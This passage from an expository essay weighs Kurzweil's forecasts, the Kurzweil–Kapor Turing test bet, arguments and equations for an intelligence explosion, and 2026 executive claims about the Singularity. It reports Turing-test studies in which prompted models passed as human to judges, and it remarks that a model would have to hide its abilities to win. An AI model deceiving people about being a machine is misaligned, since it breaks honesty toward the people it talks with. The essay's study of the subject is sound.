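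In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. This time 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements on 105 statements, as Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports.

| Marked by | Year forecast | Statements | True or mostly true | Undecided or partly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
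| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The volunteers called 52 per cent of the 2019 forecasts simply false. They unanimously judged five forecasts false, all about virtual reality or touch at a distance. The forecast they rated most accurate was that society would still have an underclass. The second, which was more impressive, was that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases somewhere recorded almost everything they did.

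Estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy vary with the list of predictions used. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 per cent.

Even a reliable percentage would not show how good a forecaster Kurzweil is, because nobody had collected comparable forecasts from other people in 1999. Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was much better than chance, since a specific forecast can be wrong in many more ways than it can be right. He also suspected that most people would have done a lot worse. But several of the forecasts depend on the same assumption about faster chips, so that assumption affects the score several times, whether it is right or wrong.

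### How the wording decides the score

Kurzweil predicted that the average household in 2009 would have more than a hundred computers, most of them inside appliances and communication systems. He rated this prediction essentially correct, citing an estimate that the average home contained about 30 embedded processors and adding about three dozen for a car. By that count, a household would need two cars to reach a hundred. The processors in the home alone come to less than a third of the number he predicted.

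He also predicted that most portable computers would not have keyboards. A reader in 1999 would probably have pictured a laptop, and laptops still had keyboards ten years later. Kurzweil marked the forecast correct because he counted music players, cameras and phones as portable computers. In his favor, his original passage described devices that make phone calls and give directions, which fits smartphones well. A strict assessor could answer that touchscreen phones still display a keyboard for typing.

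Dividing a forecast into parts can change how it is scored. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. He marked the whole passage wrong and called it about ten years off. Armstrong's stricter procedure counted the remark about local roads as a separate forecast, and one volunteer marked it true. Ten years later, intelligent roads had still not arrived, and engineers had put the intelligence into the cars instead.

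Kurzweil's lenient grading of his own forecasts is hardest to defend on dictation. He had predicted that people would create most of their text by speaking to a computer, and he marked this partially correct even though he conceded that most text was not created that way.

Rennie found the same difficulty in a 2005 talk, in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, this was false. If Kurzweil meant only that phones and other small devices would do the work of computers, it was already coming true, and some of his audience probably carried such devices.

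Kurzweil fairly replies that when he makes such forecasts, critics tell him he is wrong by decades or centuries, so an error of a few years should not count as a victory for them. But he began studying trends to time his inventions well, and a company that had launched a dictation product for the mass market in 2009 would have lost a lot of money by being a few years early.

Kurzweil predicted that a $6,000 computer in 2019 would perform 20 million billion calculations per second. *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple desktop that cost over $10,000 and managed 11 trillion, nearly 2,000 times fewer. A fairer comparison would be four of the best gaming graphics cards of the time, which would have cost about $5,000 and managed more than 50 trillion. That is still nearly 400 times too few, a gap of about eight and a half doublings, which would take 17 years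 at one doubling every two years.

A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that Kurzweil had predicted software much better than hardware and biology. Speech recognition, machine translation and neural networks had all advanced roughly as he said, though some only just met his 2019 date. If that pattern holds, his forecast for AI deserves more trust than his forecasts for medicine and nanorobots.

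### The bet on 2029

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his main forecasts of human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. He also expected medicine to begin extending life faster than people aged around 2030, for those who looked after themselves, and nanorobots to connect human brains to the cloud in the 2030s.

In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on Kurzweil's forecast that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet against it. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, if Kapor wins, and to Kurzweil's foundation if he loses.

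Alan Turing left many details of his test open, so Kurzweil published a set of rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002). Three judges question four candidates, one computer and three people the judges do not know. Each judge exchanges text messages with each candidate for two hours, for a total of 24 hours of interviews (quoted in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*). To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer must do at least as well as two of the three people.

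Kapor argued that a machine without a body or a childhood would lack the experiences that people draw on in conversation, and that a good judge would notice. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2002, because language models trained on what millions of people wrote about their bodies and childhoods can describe such experiences convincingly without having had them.

In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman persuaded a third of the judges at a London event, in five-minute conversations, that it was a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. The character's age and nationality excused its mistakes. Some newspapers announced that a computer had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil, who stood to win the bet, was unimpressed and published a transcript to show why, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He expected many more doubtful claims before a computer really passed.

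In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported a much better result. Their study had 284 participants. Those who acted as judges exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to behave like an introverted young person who used internet slang, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the real person. Without those instructions, they picked it 36 per cent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time.

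Also in 2025, Sharon Temtsin and colleagues gave their judges as long as they wanted, and all but one judge correctly identified the computer. The study used an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, so the two results do not show how much of the difference came from the extra time. But longer interviews should help the judges, who can return to earlier answers and look for contradictions. The bet allows 24 times as long as Jones and Bergen did.

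Winning the bet will take more than skill. The computer must also hide whatever it does better than people, because solving a hard equation in a second would give it away. AI companies also train their assistants to say that they are machines. Someone would therefore have to prepare a model specially for the contest.

Forecasters nevertheless favour Kurzweil. On Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, the forecast for *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (2020) was 85 per cent in September 2025, from 524 people. On a similar question, about when an AI would first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, the median forecast was April 2029, with about a one-in-four chance that it would take until after 2033. That implies a less than 75 per cent chance of a pass before 2030, so forecasters either thought this test was harder than the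 bet's or had not compared the two.

In a film Kurzweil made about the Singularity, an AI called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would win their bet if that happened, but thinks his own vision of the future would still have been essentially correct.

### When AGI arrives depends on what it is

In a 2024 interview with The Guardian, Kurzweil defined human-level AI as a system that matches the most skilled humans in most respects. He allowed a few more years for abilities such as writing an Oscar-winning screenplay. Meeting this definition takes much more than holding a conversation, so Kurzweil could win the bet and still be wrong about AGI. People may also disagree about what counts as "most respects", much as they disagreed about his forecasts for 2009.

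By July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The weaker system must pass a Turing test, do well at school mathematics and language puzzles, and learn to play an old video game. The stronger one must pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions in many subjects, write programs and assemble a model car. Kurzweil's date falls between the two, although neither definition quite matches his.

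AI researchers have tended to be more cautious. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them. Their combined answers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. A year earlier, the date for the same question was 2060. The 2023 survey instead asked some researchers when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the date from their answers was 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Changing the question moved the forecast by 69 years, far more than the 18 years between Kurzweil's date of 2029 and the researchers' 2047.

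### A year of life for every year lived

Kurzweil forecasts that people will reach longevity escape velocity around 2030, meaning that they will gain at least a year of remaining life expectancy every year. In 2001 he wrote that medicine would be adding more than a year every year within ten years. By 2016, Luu found, the date had become 2029, so it had moved back 18 years in 15. It has hardly moved since, so the forecast can soon be tested.

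Kurzweil based the 2001 forecast on the claim that human longevity was already increasing by almost half a year every year. Luu puts the true figure at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, as fewer people died young. That catching up can't continue indefinitely, and it doesn't show that the oldest people can live longer.

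The figures since then show no acceleration. From 2001 to 2024, American life expectancy at birth rose from about 77 years to 79, and Americans aged 65 went from expecting about 18 more years to just under 20. Both gains are roughly one month a year. Medicine would have to raise that rate twelvefold by 2030. World life expectancy rose faster, from about 67 to 73, but still by only three or four months a year. Nobody has yet lived longer than Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at the age of 122.

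Kurzweil can object that national averages include people who smoke, overeat or die of overdoses, whereas he made his promise to people who are diligent about their health. Good habits do add years to a life, but someone who quits smoking gains those years only once, while escape velocity requires a new gain every year. Those yearly gains would have to come from treatments that do not yet exist. Kurzweil could still be right about 2030, since an average can't rule out a sudden breakthrough, but these figures show that he can't get there by extending the existing trend, which is the method his authority rests on.

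### What a correct date would confirm

Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most meetings and most teaching would take place at a distance. Both forecasts were wrong for 2019, but they came true in many countries a few months later because a pandemic closed offices and schools. Kurzweil was right that computers would make remote meetings and teaching possible, but he did not foresee why people would switch to them.

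Human-level AI in 2029 would be a far greater success for Kurzweil, because he named the year three decades ahead, when many experts thought he was off by generations. It would also support his belief that cheaper computing would make such machines possible. But his reasons for the date would be only partly right, because he expected the software to come from brain scans and developers have got this far without them. A correct date would therefore not be evidence for his forecasts about brain scanning.

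The year 2029 also falls within Vinge's window. A computer that passed every test that year would be equally good evidence for Vinge, who expected the machines to end the human era, and for Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with them.

It would not show that nanorobots can enter a living brain safely, or that an upload would be the same person as the original. AI might well speed up the search for drugs against ageing, as Kurzweil hopes, but doctors would still have to test those drugs on people and wait, probably for many years, to find out whether they lived longer.

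## 2010 to 2026: the intelligence explosion as an argument and as an equation

Human-level AI could arrive on the date Kurzweil predicted and then improve only at the pace of an ordinary technology such as cars. An intelligence explosion would follow only if machines could keep designing better machines, and Good had asserted in a few sentences in 1965 that they could. From 2010 onwards, philosophers divided his claim into premises so that critics could say which one they rejected, and economists turned it into equations with quantities that people could try to measure.

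### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" meant superintelligence, which he placed at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
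4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. He also attached the condition "absent defeaters" to every line. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war that destroyed every chip factory. If machines lacked the capacity to design better machines, the argument would be wrong, because a lack of capacity doesn't count as a defeater. Tom can accept all four lines and still campaign for his treaty, because the treaty would be a defeater.

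Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The first was that the brain appears to be a machine whose parts obey physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He set Searle's objection aside by judging intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine that acted superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. His second argument was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that intelligent life might be an extraordinary fluke, and that anyone who wonders about it necessarily lives on a planet where the fluke happened. Chalmers's later reply to his critics gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

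The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Simulating a brain has the same limitation, because a more accurate simulation is no more intelligent than the brain it copies. But people can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, so an AI built that way should soon have a more intelligent successor. Someone who rejects this premise has to believe that humans happen to be close to the limit of possible intelligence, or of what humans can create, and Chalmers found both unlikely.

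### The proportionality thesis

The third premise is Good's explosion. It rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can build one 10 per cent more intelligent again, and so on. Reaching superintelligence, if that means a hundredfold increase, takes 49 generations at that rate, or seven if each machine is twice as intelligent as the last. For the conclusion to follow, the thesis therefore has to hold for several dozen generations at most.

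It could fail earlier because intelligence has a ceiling, because each gain is smaller than the last, or because more intelligent systems are not better designers. Chalmers thought shrinking gains were perhaps the most serious of these obstacles. He replied that small differences in ability can produce large differences in results. His example was Turing, who was not vastly more intelligent than an average person but helped to design the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. The example shows that a small advantage can matter enormously once, but it is little evidence about whether the fortieth machine in a series would still gain as much as the first.

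The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains would approach a limit. Chalmers answered that he had defined each new generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount, so his series could not approach a limit. That definition makes the argument valid, but supporters still have to show that such generations would keep appearing. Chalmers agreed that this was a difficult question and thought the prospects for a singularity might largely depend on it. A journal's special issue carried 26 commentaries on his article, about seven of them wholeheartedly sceptical, and he was mildly disappointed that none focused on the proportionality thesis.

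A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences at Berkeley parodied Good's argument by imagining a "superteacher" who surpasses every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Yet teachers have trained other teachers for thousands of years without any explosion. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the capacity of the brain limits what pupils can learn. A supporter of Good's argument can reply that a machine's designer can enlarge its capacity, whereas a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has.

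Even if one ability improved explosively, the abilities people care about might not improve with it. Chalmers showed that the argument doesn't require a general notion of intelligence. It needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and another that rises with it, such as scientific reasoning. He found such a link more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. Maria, who expects superintelligence to end disease and poverty, must therefore also assume that progress in designing machines would lead to progress in medicine and politics.

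### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad granted that machines might approach human intelligence and that "general intelligence" is a coherent idea, but he objected to the assumptions about growth. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. In a model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, it doubles in seven and a half months, increases a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad considers claims like this improbable from the start and thinks their supporters need correspondingly strong evidence.

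Chalmers's version requires less growth. A hundredfold increase over 40 years, which would fit his timetable, works out to about 12 per cent a year. But that growth must still continue long after the machines have surpassed the people who first built them, and Thorstad warns that rapid growth often turns out to be the start of an S-curve, as it did with world population.

He also argues that ideas become harder to find as research advances, because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive, and companies kept Moore's law going only by putting far more money and labour into it.

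The best reply is that human researchers did not multiply whenever chips improved, but artificial researchers could. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research it can do with a given amount of computing power, and let L be the amount of research labour. A standard model from economics is

dA/dt = cL^λ A^(1 − β).

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and c is a constant. If L stays fixed, percentage growth slows down as A rises. But once software does the research, L rises in proportion to A, even if nobody adds a single chip. The equation becomes

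dA/dt = kA^(1 + λ − β),

where k is another constant. If λ is greater than β, this is hyperbolic growth. Ideas can therefore become steadily harder to find without preventing an explosion, as long as the number of artificial researchers grows fast enough to make up for it.

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that this is a model of a "labour explosion", in which the machines become faster or more numerous but no more intelligent. He thinks the model may understate what could happen, because such machines could also do research on making themselves more intelligent.

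Thorstad also argues from bottlenecks and physical limits. If AI did 80 per cent of all research work instantly and people did the other 20 per cent at their old speed, research would go only five times as fast. Experiments are a likely bottleneck. In simulations reported in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026), even a perfect chooser of hypotheses needed about 95 times as long when each test took 100 times as long. Supporters can answer that AI will take over the remaining tasks too, and that tests of software are usually much quicker than tests of drugs or chip factories. They would still have to show this for every essential task, because the slowest one would limit the overall speed.

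Physical limits are better evidence of where an explosion would end than of whether it would begin. Ord points out that progress could stop far below those limits, for instance because silicon chips have reached their best possible design, or because no training data exists for skills that people can't put into words. An explosion that stopped there would not produce the near-omniscient machines that some writers take for granted.

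Thorstad's remaining objection is about what "intelligence" measures. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and it is hard to say what that could mean. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper cites research finding that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding.

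But the description depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. If a program gains 400 points every ten years, its rating grows linearly while its odds grow exponentially. Ord therefore doubts that there is a simple answer to how fast chess programs have improved. This weakens Thorstad's objection, but it also weakens the case of any supporter who cites an exponential curve as evidence of rising intelligence. Chalmers had noticed that if his own argument succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so supporters must explain why their scale is the natural one.

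Together, these objections are a good reason not to be confident in an explosion. They don't show that one is impossible or even very unlikely, because even if the strongest objection is right and ideas become harder to find, the result still depends on the values of λ and β. Someone who agrees with Thorstad can still expect human-level AI soon.

### Nordhaus's tests

The American economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs of the Singularity in ordinary economic statistics. He meant a point after which computing makes the growth of the whole economy accelerate sharply. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2012, but falling computer prices alone would not cause this acceleration, because people also need food, and factories also need labour, energy and materials.

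Nordhaus's key question is how easily information can replace other things. Suppose people spend equal amounts on information and handicrafts, and information then becomes a thousand times cheaper relative to handicrafts. If people readily substitute one for the other, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, information rises to about 85 per cent of their spending, and the economy begins to grow about as fast as computing improves. With an elasticity of 0.75, information falls to about 15 per cent, and slow progress in handicrafts limits growth. The same applies to production, where the outcome depends on how easily companies can replace labour and materials with computing. Quiggin's knife-edge comes from similar reasoning.

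*Failed Singularity Model*, by the economist Robin Hanson, describes one of Nordhaus's simulations. The number of workers stays constant, technology makes capital 10 per cent more productive every year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. This Singularity doesn't require machines that improve themselves, so a person could accept it and reject Good's argument.

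Nordhaus derived six tests from the model and applied them to data from the United States.

| Measure | What the model predicts | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Faster and faster growth | Growth was slowing | Fail |
| Capital's share of national income | A rise towards 100 per cent | A slow rise | Pass |
| Prices of capital goods | An ever faster fall | No acceleration | Fail |
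| Capital compared with output | A rise | A slow fall | Fail |
| Share of information technology in all capital | A rise until it dominates | A slow rise | Pass |
| Wages | Faster and faster growth | Growth was slowing | Fail |

The economy passed two tests and failed four. Even the trends that passed were so slow that they would not lead to the Singularity before 2100, according to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post about the paper on a forum for effective altruists.

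The six tests are not independent, since wages tend to follow productivity. They are also of little use for detecting an explosion that begins inside a few companies, because AI software could improve very quickly for a year or two before it visibly affected American wages or the country's stock of buildings and machines. Nordhaus's results are evidence that computers were not already pushing the whole economy towards a Singularity in 2015. He hoped people would keep repeating the tests to track any change, and the results would be more informative now that companies are investing heavily in AI.

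Nordhaus also recalls the computer scientist and economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can, but expected them to raise productivity only at roughly the usual pace. Nordhaus thinks these beliefs fit badly together, because machines that could duplicate human workers would probably make productivity grow much faster. Anyone who expects both human-level AI and ordinary economic growth has to explain what would keep growth from speeding up.

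### Rapid progress, explosion and singularity

If AI made research ten times faster and kept it at that speed, each year would bring ten years of ordinary progress. This rapid progress would make the curve steeper without changing its shape. In an intelligence explosion, the growth rate itself keeps rising for some time because each improvement speeds up the next. In a mathematical singularity, the quantity being measured passes every finite level before a fixed date.

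Rapid progress and an explosion are physically possible, but a singularity in the speed of computers or the number of machines is not, because both require energy and matter, which are in finite supply. Ord found another obstacle, which would take effect much earlier. Developers have to design, train and test each system before it can help with the next, and Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time. Most recent models instead treat self-improvement as smooth, with each gain taking effect instantly.

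Let T₁ be the length of the first round, T₂ the length of the second and so on, and let G₁, G₂ and so on be the gains in capability from each round. Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when both of these conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total.
- G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + … grows without limit.

If only finitely many rounds fit before a given date, and each adds a finite amount, then capability on that date is finite. For capability to become infinite by then, the generation times must shrink fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit. The gains must also add up to more than any finite number, because otherwise capability would stay below some ceiling even after infinitely many rounds.

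The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985 that meets both conditions. Suppose that engineers need two years to double the speed of computers, and that AI programs running on those computers then take over the engineers' work. After the first doubling, the programs work twice as fast, so the next takes one year. The one after that takes six months. The total is

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years.

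After each round, the time left until the four-year mark equals the length of the round just finished, so there is always time for another round half as long. Chalmers considered a version in which each generation of machines is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. In that version, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four years.

Compare this with a machine whose capability starts at 10 and is squared in every round, but whose rounds always take two years:

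| Rounds completed | Solomonoff: years elapsed | Solomonoff: speed | Fixed rounds: years elapsed | Fixed rounds: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 8 | 6 | 100 million |
| 4 | 3.75 | 16 | 8 | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 3.996 | 1,024 | 20 | 1 followed by 1,024 zeros |

After the same number of rounds, the second machine is far ahead, but it never reaches a singularity, because only ten rounds fit into 20 years and only fifty into a century. Solomonoff's example would reach a singularity after four years even if each round added just one unit of speed, provided each still took half as long as the last, so shorter rounds matter more than larger gains for reaching a singularity.

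The rounds also have to shrink quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. If the second takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long and the fourth a quarter as long, the total time grows without limit. With a first round of two years, a thousand rounds take about 15 years and a million take about 29, so only finitely many rounds are finished by any given date. Moravec found that machine speed must rise more steeply than this. If the nth round takes 1/n² as long as the first, all the rounds together take about 3.3 years.

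Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero, because training a model or building a chip factory takes some minimum time. Suppose that no round in Solomonoff's example could take less than a week. The doublings would reach that limit after seven rounds, just before the end of the fourth year. From then on, speed would double every week. This growth would be exponential, so speed would never become infinite, but it would still rise fast enough to worry anyone who had to keep the machines under control.

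Ord considers it plausible that progress will begin as an exponential at human speed, accelerate as AI takes over the research, settle into a much faster exponential when generation times stop falling, and finally level off. In the smooth equations, growth is faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite only in a narrow range of cases, such as Kurzweil's preferred double exponential. When progress comes in separate rounds, such growth normally occurs if each proportional gain is larger than the last. The theorem therefore rules out a singularity only in the strict sense.

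A measure can become infinite without anything physical doing so. A machine that makes a mistake in one task out of a thousand completes about a thousand tasks per mistake. If it stops making mistakes, that number becomes infinite, but its success rate has only risen from 99.9 per cent to 100 per cent. Similarly, physicists found that their equations seemed to become infinite at the edge of a black hole only because of the coordinates they had chosen. Ord warns that METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task an AI can complete with a given reliability, could behave in the same way. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at one kind of computer work, but might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

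### Recognising an explosion early

Measurements over a limited period can't settle which kind of growth is under way. If capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the third, growth would be faster than exponential, but it would not necessarily lead to a singularity. According to Ord, predicting the outcome would also require knowing how far the generation time could still fall.

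Li and colleagues asked how soon an observer could tell an explosion from steady exponential growth. In their model, improvements arrive at random, as research ideas do, and each one raises the average rate at which the next ones arrive. Whether an explosion happens still depends on whether λ is greater than β, but randomness replaces the single date with a range of possible dates. The range narrows only in proportion to the time left, so a forecaster who could easily be wrong by a tenth of the remaining time a year before the explosion could still be wrong by a tenth of it a week before.

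Spotting the acceleration takes many observations because the time between ideas varies randomly, which hides a gradual trend. Suppose every improvement raises capability by 10 per cent, and the growth rate rises by 31 per cent each time capability doubles. Under the model's formula, detecting the acceleration with an error rate of 5 per cent takes about 29 improvements. By then capability would be about sixteen times its starting level, and roughly two-thirds of the expected time before the explosion would have passed. This is close to the best possible case, because the observer in the model sees every idea as it arrives and knows the original rate exactly. People outside a laboratory see only papers and new products, usually months late.

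The team also gives some support to Ord's conclusion. If every improvement takes a fixed time to come into use, however short, the model never reaches infinity, though growth is still faster than exponential. A week's delay for safety tests, for example, would rule out a true singularity but might slow an explosion very little.

### AI research in 2026

The figure of 31 per cent follows from estimates that Chan and colleagues published in September 2026. They argued that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months. Li and colleagues report their central estimates as 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of the software's efficiency makes further percentage gains about twice as hard to find. But it also doubles the research labour, which alone would multiply progress by about 2.6, so the growth rate rises by 31 per cent. If software initially improves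 at a rate equivalent to doubling every four and a half months, the smooth equation reaches infinity in less than 17 months.

The result depends heavily on λ. A value of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers produce more than twice as much progress. In the standard economic model that Ord describes, λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and take time to coordinate. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, growth would be slightly slower than exponential, with no explosion. The assumption about how well researchers work together can therefore determine whether the model reaches infinity in 17 months or never, and economists are a long way from measuring that precisely.

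AI companies have published figures about their own research, but these do not directly measure progress. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that by mid-August its coding agents, programs that write and run code with little supervision, were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of a human employee. Its researchers were also running more experiments and giving the agents more complex tasks. An agent that spends all night on a mistaken idea adds as much to the running time as one that makes a discovery, so the figure does not mean that OpenAI had effectively quadrupled its research staff. OpenAI also noted that people still had to steer the work and that its computing power had grown over the same period, which makes the agents' effect hard to isolate.

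Even a real acceleration would not show that the feedback sustains itself. METR's guess that AI's help with research caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic could be correct even if λ remained below β. In that case AI would speed up research, but the extra labour would not keep up with the growing difficulty of finding ideas. To test whether the feedback sustains itself, researchers would have to measure how much each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, and whether that effect persists over several generations.

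Counting ideas is difficult too. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its internal models. The manuscripts formed 372 families of related results, and many, but not all, had proofs that a computer could check. A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Someone who treated each manuscript as a new idea would count many results more than once and include some that are wrong. Even correct results in pure mathematics may not help improve the next AI model.

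Ord suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training. Time is much easier to measure than intelligence, and it has the same meaning on every scale. If the time between generations stopped shrinking, the companies could still make rapid progress, but any further acceleration would have to come from larger gains per generation.

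## 2025 and 2026: executives announce that the Singularity has begun

For most of the idea's history, people described the Singularity as a future event. In 2025 and 2026, the heads of several technology companies began to say that it had already started, although no laboratory had reported a machine that kept improving itself without human help.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, began with a joke. On 4 January 2025 he posted a story in six words: "near the singularity; unclear which side". He explained that it could be about the idea that we live in a computer simulation, or about the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment of a takeoff happens. On 23 February Elon Musk wrote, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) quotes this post in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

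In June, Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was past the event horizon and that "the takeoff has started". He described a much calmer singularity than Vinge had. He thought people would quickly get used to each advance, just as they marvel when a computer writes a beautiful paragraph and soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. He predicted that in the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes, but intelligence and energy would be wildly abundant. Scientists had told him that AI already made them two or three times more productive, and some of that extra work went into building better AI. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said it was not the same as a system that rewrites its own code without help.

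The announcements became blunter in 2026. In January Musk wrote that "we have entered the singularity" (Kahn 2026, *Welcome to the singularity*). On 20 May Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". He described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal, so he was not claiming that the singularity had begun. Musk next posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July, according to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*. Three days later the podcast *Relentless* released an interview in which Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He expected it to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*).

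The payments company Stripe gave the Singularity a starting date. Its chief executive, Patrick Collison, opened the company's conference on 29 April by calling the day "day 119 of the singularity", according to The Blaze's *This company just bet billions on the singularity happening this year* (2026). In a letter to investors on 19 August, Stripe (2026) called the term fuzzy and perhaps overworked, but wrote that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". Kahn quotes the letter as announcing that the world entered the singularity on that day. The original wording is weaker, because a company can decide to act as if something has begun without claiming to have discovered that it has.

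In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok. "The singularity is here," he said, and he thought convincing evidence had appeared that year. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026), his reasons were that AI was solving hard problems in mathematics, physics and biology, and that he expected the discoveries to lead to better technology and so to better AI. He also presented an extreme scenario in which the American economy grows from about $31 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, or roughly 9 per cent a year.

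After Altman's interview, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry, objected that none of the executives had defined the word. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus added that, as far as he knew, only he had asked them to. He also noted that Musk had been saying such things since 2017. Stripe and Clark, who spoke later, did say what they had in mind. Stripe was referring to new companies, and Clark to faster science.

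### Four older meanings

The executives seldom define the Singularity, so the fairest test of their claim is to compare what had happened by late 2026 with what earlier writers meant by the term.

| Older meaning | Who relied on it in 2025 and 2026 | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ever faster change | Clark, Stripe | Met in AI and parts of mathematics, but not in the economy as a whole |
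| Loss of foresight | Altman in January 2025, Stripe in part | Partly met at most |
| Machines that improve themselves | Altman in June 2025 | Partly met, with people still in charge of the process |
| Merger of people and machines | Altman, who expects it to be slow | Unmet |

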